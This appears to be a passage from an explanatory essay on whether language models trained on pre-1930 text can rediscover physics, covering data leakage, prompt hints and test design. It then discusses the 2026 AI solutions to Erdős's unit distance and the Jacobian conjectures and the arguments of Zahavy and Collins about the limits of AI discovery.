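A date cutoff keeps later knowledge out of a model only if the training documents are dated correctly. One version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed several New Deal laws, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

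Some documents carry the wrong date, and others are old works with new material added, such as an editor's introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. The newest systems for transcribing scanned pages use language models, and Levine and colleagues found that these sometimes insert modern facts into old text.

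Luo and colleagues used stricter controls for their model, TypewriterLM. It has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, and it trained for about 2.6 passes over 54 billion tokens. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices, and derived the model's token vocabulary from the old text alone.

They still found leaks, and traced two of them to library catalogues, which may list every volume of a series under the year the series began. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which appears in a congressional journal that began in 1789. The same error could be serious for the Einstein test. Volumes on general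 relativity from a physics journal founded in 1880 might end up in a corpus that supposedly ends in 1911.

Translations cause a similar problem. After training his Polish models, Kocur found 90 documents that were certainly too recent, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. The library had classified them by the period of the original work. They made up 0.04% of the corpus, and the highest estimate for all later text from that library was 0.38%. A small share can matter if it covers the subject of the test. In the contamination study by Spiesberger and colleagues, duplicates of test questions raised scores when they made up the same share of the training data.

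Searching for telltale words catches only some of these documents. Kocur's list included "Hitler" and "Gestapo", but he notes that a modern book can avoid modern vocabulary. An introduction to relativity from 1920 might contain no suspicious word except "relativity", which was already in use before 1911. Dates in the text can also mislead. One document from 1908 mentions 1968 because a loan was due to end that year, and a scanning error turned 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopaedia.

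### Modern teachers

Modern knowledge can also enter a historical model when it is trained to answer questions. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They then trained it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging its answers, which raised its average score for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version trained with a modern judge wrote in lists because of the judge's preferences.

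A judge can teach a model facts as well as style. Each choice between two answers gives the model at most one bit of information, but training can include many thousands of choices. If a judge with modern knowledge prefers answers in which light comes in packets, the model can learn to describe light that way even if its training texts never do. This is a particular concern for Machina Mirabilis because its most impressive answer was that light comes in packets.

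Luo and colleagues tried to close this route by restricting the answers used to fine-tune TypewriterLM. Apart from common function words such as "the" and "this", every word in an answer had to come from the old passage it was based on, and a program rejected any answer that broke this rule. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. TypewriterLM then learned from these to write the questions for about 288,000 more. Modern models still helped choose which examples to keep, so they could have influenced the selection, but they could not add words to the answers.

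The restriction may have made TypewriterLM less helpful. In a comparison on 376 prompts, a modern judge preferred its answers to those of Hla's model at most 46.5% of the time, although TypewriterLM is more than twice as large. Hla's model was trained on answers that modern models wrote freely.

Luo and colleagues checked for leaks by asking several models about events before and after their cutoffs. An answer counts as correct in the table only if it gives the right year and another correct detail. The science scores are for the base models on a hard set of school science questions, on which guessing would score about 25%. The other scores are for versions trained to answer questions.

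| Model | Cutoff | Tokens of text | School science | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 22 billion | 24% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion | 28% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 260 billion | 36% | 34.5% | 0.0% |

The last column does not rule out leakage, because a model that recalls few of the events in its corpus will also recall few of those that leaked in. If Hla's corpus contained accounts of 1% of the 1,246 later events in the test, and the model recalled these as rarely as earlier events, it would get only 0.7 of them right on average, so a score of zero would be unsurprising. Under a looser standard that does not require the year, all three models got some later events right, at rates from 0.2% to 0.9%.

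### Small models and poor scans

Machina Mirabilis scored at chance on school science questions, while Qwen3 4B, a modern base model of similar size, scored 52%. A model that scores at chance on these questions would almost certainly fail to discover general relativity, whether or not language models can make such discoveries in principle. Its failure therefore provides almost no evidence on that question.

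Much of the problem is the shortage of text. In the scaling formula that Arora and Goyal used, the term for limited data is 0.52 for Hla's 22 billion tokens, 0.26 for talkie's 260 billion and 0.11 for Olmo 3's pretraining text. A larger model would not reduce Hla's 0.52. The formula describes modern text, so these figures are only a rough guide. Levine and colleagues estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which would bring the term below 0.18 and, they think, support a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text than a 1930 cutoff.

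Poor text quality adds to the difficulty. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

Cleaning can also remove the equations and numbers a physicist would need most. Luo and colleagues discarded fragments with a high proportion of symbols, which may have included many equations. Kocur dropped lines with too few alphabetic words, and these lines contained 52% of the digits in his text. A corpus prepared this way could keep a discussion of planetary orbits but lose the table of observations. The talkie and TypewriterLM corpora are also almost entirely in English, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he drew on published in German.

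A test can also underestimate what a historical model has learned. Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday scenes from a common-sense test in nineteenth-century prose. With the new wording, the score of Hla's base model rose from 32% to 36% and TypewriterLM's rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3 4B's fell from 66% to 54%. In the test on historical events, training talkie to answer questions raised its recall of earlier events from 2.9% to 34.5%. Some of this gain may have come from its conversations with Claude, but a base model can clearly contain information that it does not produce when asked.

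A model's failure to discover general relativity would be more informative if a similar model could handle the theory after reading about it. Kocur mentions Ranke-4B, a family of historical models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The later models could be asked to explain general relativity and work out its consequences. Their success would at least rule out the explanation that models of this size cannot handle the theory at all. If they failed, the earliest model's failure to discover the theory would be little evidence about discovery. Easier targets would also help, because inventing a theory of gravity is much harder than changing a sign in a cipher.

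### When the prompt picks out the anomaly

Success would also be hard to interpret, because the prompt could give away part of the answer. Before general relativity, the only known conflict between Newton's theory of gravity and observation was a tiny unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* recounts that astronomers attributed this shift to a hidden planet they called Vulcan. This was a reasonable guess. A prompt that attributes the shift to a fault in Newton's theory has already ruled out Vulcan and directed the model towards a new theory of gravity.

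Suppose physicists in some period had 200 unexplained observations, each of which could be due to a mistake in any of 20 assumptions. A prompt that names the right observation and the right assumption has already picked one of 4,000 combinations. The model still has to find a replacement for the assumption, which may be very difficult, but it no longer has to identify which problem is worth solving.

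Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models cannot make the leap from experience to new axioms. Einstein's leap began with imagining free fall and acceleration, so a prompt that includes his elevator thought experiment already supplies much of what Zahavy thinks a model cannot do.

Such hints are easy to include by accident. The Einstein test warns against them, but its example for special relativity asks the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had measured time dilation by 1905. It follows from the theory, so the question would give the system one of the results it was supposed to find.

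Researchers could measure how much the prompt contributes by giving the same model hints of increasing strength. The first prompt might ask only what is wrong with current physics. Later ones could add the observation, then the faulty assumption and finally the thought experiment. If the model finds the idea only after the last hint, it has completed an argument that someone else set up. That would still be useful, since scientists could supply the setup, but it would be much less than Hassabis has in mind.

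Researchers would also need to judge the answers by more than how closely they resemble the right words. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan wants to assess AI systems on how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as how accurately they predict. This would help to distinguish a theory from a fit to the data, which also mattered for the models trained on orbits.

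General relativity also makes a prediction that would be hard to reach by luck. If light falls like ordinary matter, Newton's theory implies that a ray passing the edge of the sun bends by about 0.87 arcseconds. General relativity predicts 1.75. A model trained only on text from before 1911 would have done much more than repeat plausible words if it derived the second figure with valid working and without Einstein's elevator thought experiment in its prompt. But the figure appears in many later books, so the testers would have to search the corpus for it before giving the model credit.

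## Do AI solutions to open mathematical problems go beyond recombination?

In 2026, AI models solved several famous open mathematical problems. The models cannot have copied solutions that did not exist, but they could have copied the parts. Their training data was broad and mostly undisclosed, so these cases are less controlled than experiments with a held-out colour and shape. Mathematicians have described two of the solutions closely enough to show what was new in them: the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July.

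### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. In a large square grid, almost every point has four nearest neighbours, so there are about 2n pairs.

Shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit gives more pairs. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65 spacings, which makes about 8n pairs. Multiplying 65 = 5 × 13 by another suitable prime, 17, doubles the number of neighbours to 32. But the distance also gets longer, so the grid has to be much larger. Erdős showed that this method gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that this happens for every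 arrangement.

OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

The grid points can be written as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers belong to a number field, a system in which one can add, multiply and divide. The proof uses larger number fields, roughly as follows:

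1. Choose a field in which each number has f coordinates, each of them a point in a plane. Numbers with a fixed denominator then form a grid in a space of many dimensions.
2. Find many numbers that have length 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of them to a grid point moves it exactly one unit in each plane.
3. Keep the grid points within a bounded region and record only one coordinate of each, which gives points in a single plane.
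4. Repeat this with larger and larger f, keeping the region and the prime numbers used in step 2 fixed.

Each increase in f then multiplies both the number of points and the number of pairs. With 100^f points and 110^f pairs, for example, the exponent would be log 110/log 100, or about 1.02, however large f is.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and colleagues identify the growing fields of step 4 as a novel ingredient. They credit earlier number theorists with other crucial ideas, including a 1964 theorem that guarantees suitable fields exist. Mathematicians had already used such fields to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres, but those problems involve many dimensions from the start.

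There was less reason to try fields of growing size in the plane. Sawin explains that the most natural generalisation keeps one field fixed and gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever field one chooses, so there was no sign that larger fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He also thought of letting the size grow, but found the idea daunting because such attempts often fail.

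Opinions differ on how original the proof is. Arul Shankar, another of the paper's nine authors, writes that it shows models can have "original ingenious ideas". In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the model invented nothing "fundamentally new". The two views are compatible if an ingenious idea can be a new use of known tools. 张 reports that Mullainathan sees real conceptual progress in the proof, including some small new abstractions, but notes that it draws on ideas already in the literature.

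The proof is therefore largely recombination, but it was still hard to find. Thomas Bloom says a mathematician needed time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, faith in other number fields and knowledge of the relevant theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition independently, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's, but nobody had a reason to assemble them.

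### How long a hint would an expert need?

Timothy Gowers, in the same paper, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. A rough version of the score is

2^k + t

where k is the length of the hint in bits and t is the time the expert then needs. The first term reflects the cost of trying every possible hint. There are 1,024 hints of 10 bits, but about a trillion of 40 bits.

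For the unit distance problem, Gowers offers three hints: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try number fields of growing size while keeping the primes bounded. The first hint gives 4.3 bits (−log₂ 0.05) to an expert who thought the conjecture had a 95% chance of being true, but only one bit to someone who thought it equally likely to be true or false. Gowers himself had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture.

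Gowers guesses that the full hint is fairly short. He expects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem about distances would need a longer one, because it brought in several surprising ideas. He calls this wild speculation, and nobody has measured either hint. The proposal is still useful because it treats recombination as a matter of degree, with some combinations taking far more search to find than others. He also expected AI to soon solve problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had seemed.

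### A map that merges three points

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point to a new position using only addition and multiplication. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and subtracting y² from the first number undoes it. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches the space around each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never folds or crushes the space near a point. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether another polynomial map can always undo such a map.

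On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it has no inverse. The two-dimensional case remains open.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao explains why brute force was very unlikely to find the counterexample, a polynomial map of degree seven. A general map of this kind consists of three polynomials with only 360 coefficients between them, which would have to satisfy 1,329 equations for its Jacobian determinant to be constant. Even if each coefficient were a whole number from −5 to 5, there would be about 10^375 maps to try.

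Tao also describes a simpler idea behind the map, which mathematicians worked out after the announcement. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways:

- (x − 1) times (x² − 5x + 6)
- (x − 2) times (x² − 4x + 3)
- (x − 3) times (x² − 3x + 2)

Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. A slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so anyone who knows roughly where the linear factor's root lies can still recover the pair. The map can be undone near each pair but not overall, as a counterexample requires. The difficult part is restricting the pairs so that they correspond exactly to the points of ordinary three-dimensional space. One restriction achieves this, but Tao had no fully satisfying geometric explanation of why it works. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater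 than two* (Gao, 2026) extended the construction to every higher dimension.

Arno van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, reached essentially the same map by a different route. He started with one component, x + x²y + x³z, which factors as x(1 + xy + x²z). A component of a reversible polynomial map never factors this way, so any map with this component and a constant determinant is a counterexample. He then made the simplest choice at each step until only three unknown numbers remained, and solved for them.

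No step in this route needs advanced mathematics. But van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, found the route only after a former student remarked that the AI's map had a component of this kind. The choices that reduce hundreds of unknowns to three look natural once the answer is known.

The model's contribution is less clear here than in the unit distance case. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that Alpöge's announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map. The prompts and the model's output were not public when Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* appeared later that week. The counterexample is new, but without those records one cannot tell whether the model found the right family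 of maps by itself.

### What search and checking contribute

The pass@k experiments showed that a model that rarely solves a problem may still solve it at least once in many attempts. Such a model is useful if a reliable checker can pick out the correct answer. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) points out that conjectures are particularly good targets for repeated attempts, because a single counterexample refutes a claim about infinitely many cases. It also notes that AI successes in 2026 went beyond refutations.

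Checking does not help much when the guesses are poor. A computer that tested a trillion random maps a second would make no real progress through a space of 10^375 maps. Any search that found the Jacobian counterexample must have concentrated on a tiny, promising part of that space, and the model or the person using it must have guided the search there.

A proof checker also confirms only the statement it is given, so it can miss a mistake in how the problem was stated, even if every later step is correct. According to *GPT, the Counterexample Machine*, a claimed AI disproof of another problem, the Connes rigidity conjecture, was reportedly invalid because it used an object that the conjecture excludes.

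OpenAI obtained the unit distance proof from a general-purpose model, without a checker, a team of agents or software to organise the search. Alon and colleagues say that the model produced the mathematics in one shot. It searched within its chain of thought, which ran to hundreds of pages. Shankar, who read an edited version, reports that the model spent most of its effort on counterexamples, moved quickly through ideas from many areas, and worked out the proof methodically once it reached the crucial idea.

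The choice of problem also involved a search, because OpenAI had tested its model on a collection of Erdős problems. A model with a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems has an 87% chance of solving at least one. Wood warns that readers cannot tell from a published success how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. Such failures matter for judging a model's reliability, but they do not make the successful proof less original.

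*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second system, a team of agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that later worked on the same problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the agents passed on partial results, objections and failed attempts, and they arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution, so the idea is not peculiar to one model. But the researchers chose the problem after it had been solved, and separating the model's contribution from the team's would require running Gemini without the other agents.

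### Zahavy's missing leap

Zahavy published his argument in January 2026, before either result. It has six steps:

1. There are three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction draws a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a cause or a new rule to explain something surprising.
2. Language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction. A current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions.
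3. Nobody can deduce the axioms of a theory, because they are what deduction starts from.
4. Einstein could not have found his axioms by induction either. Newton's theory fitted almost all the data, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had no reason to replace it.
5. Einstein therefore relied on abduction. He imagined what a falling person would feel and concluded that gravity and acceleration are the same thing.
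6. Language models have no physical experience from which to imagine this, so they cannot make such a leap.

Zahavy accepts that models can do an easier kind of abduction, which The Decoder compares to a doctor matching symptoms to a known disease. He also limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that, in mathematics, abstract structures might take the place of physical experience. The two results therefore do not refute him, since both are solutions to problems within accepted axioms.

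They do weaken the fourth step. In the unit distance problem, most of the evidence supported Erdős's conjecture and none of it pointed to an error, but the model looked for a counterexample anyway. Having no errors to reduce may limit what a model learns in training, but a trained model can still explore an idea that the data doesn't require. Zahavy himself says that a conflict between Newton's gravity and the theory of electromagnetism partly drove Einstein, and that an AI could plausibly notice such a conflict. He doubts it could find the right new axioms to resolve it.

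Another reply to Zahavy is that human discoveries also recombine known ideas. For general relativity, Einstein took the mathematics of curved space from earlier work, with help from Marcel Grossmann. But he also added a new assumption about nature, and neither of the mathematical results required anything similar.

Some of the supposed limits may only have applied to earlier or smaller models. Zahavy cites studies from 2024 in which models struggled with arithmetic, but GPT-6.1 Sol now does arithmetic almost perfectly. Zahavy also cites the orbit experiments by Vafa and colleagues, whose main network was small and trained only on orbits. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), success at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 did not necessarily mean that AI would make strides in research. The unit distance result came ten months later. This history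 is a good reason to distrust predictions based on old test scores, but it does not answer the sixth step, which applies to language models of any size. Zahavy supports that step mainly with Einstein's accounts of his own thinking, which show how one person made the leap but do not rule out other ways of making it.

### Collins on language and community

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, thinks that models do not belong to a community. His essay appeared days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, where the rules are fixed or someone has already cleaned the data. His examples include chess, protein folding and mathematical problems.

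Much of science is not closed in this way. The program BACON, which was said in the 1980s to have rediscovered Kepler's laws, used data that already fitted them. Kepler had to decide which observations to trust and what counted as a result. Collins argues that scientific communities make such decisions, just as the speakers of a language decide how it develops. People learn to take part by living and working in the group. Scientists who face something unforeseen also have to invent new language for it together, and he thinks an AI outside the group cannot join in.

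The two results fit his account of closed spaces, because other people had posed the problems and decided what would count as a solution. The later work also partly supports him. It took a group of mathematicians to simplify the unit distance proof, improve its exponent and connect it to earlier work. After the Jacobian announcement, several people explained and extended the counterexample within days.

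However, AI also took part in this work. Gao says Claude Fable 5 assisted with the proofs and writing, and Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations. So an AI may be able to contribute to a community without having grown up in it. Neither case tests Collins's stronger claim about new language, because mathematicians could describe both solutions with existing concepts.

### Problems without an answer key

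Recognising a correct solution is easier than recognising a good question. The sum of two random 50-digit numbers is almost certainly absent from every corpus, and any computer can check it, but nobody needs to know it. A system rewarded only for new and true statements could produce millions of such sums. Success on the unit distance and Jacobian problems meant more because Erdős and Keller had already posed questions worth answering.

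Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (July 2026) quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that machines were "abysmal" at asking questions. He found their questions boring, obviously true or obviously false. In May, Gowers had guessed that AI would soon be very good at asking interesting questions, formulating definitions and building theories. The two results cannot settle this disagreement, because people chose both problems.

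Explanation is hard to check as well. Mathew said that the Jacobian counterexample gave the "how" without the "why". Bloom thinks the unit distance proof taught mathematicians something about geometry, mainly that number theory is more useful there than they had suspected, but he notes that it brought no powerful new geometric tools. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct but can't measure how much it explains. To judge whether an AI's question or theory was good, researchers would have to see whether other mathematicians took it up and what they could do with it, which may take years.
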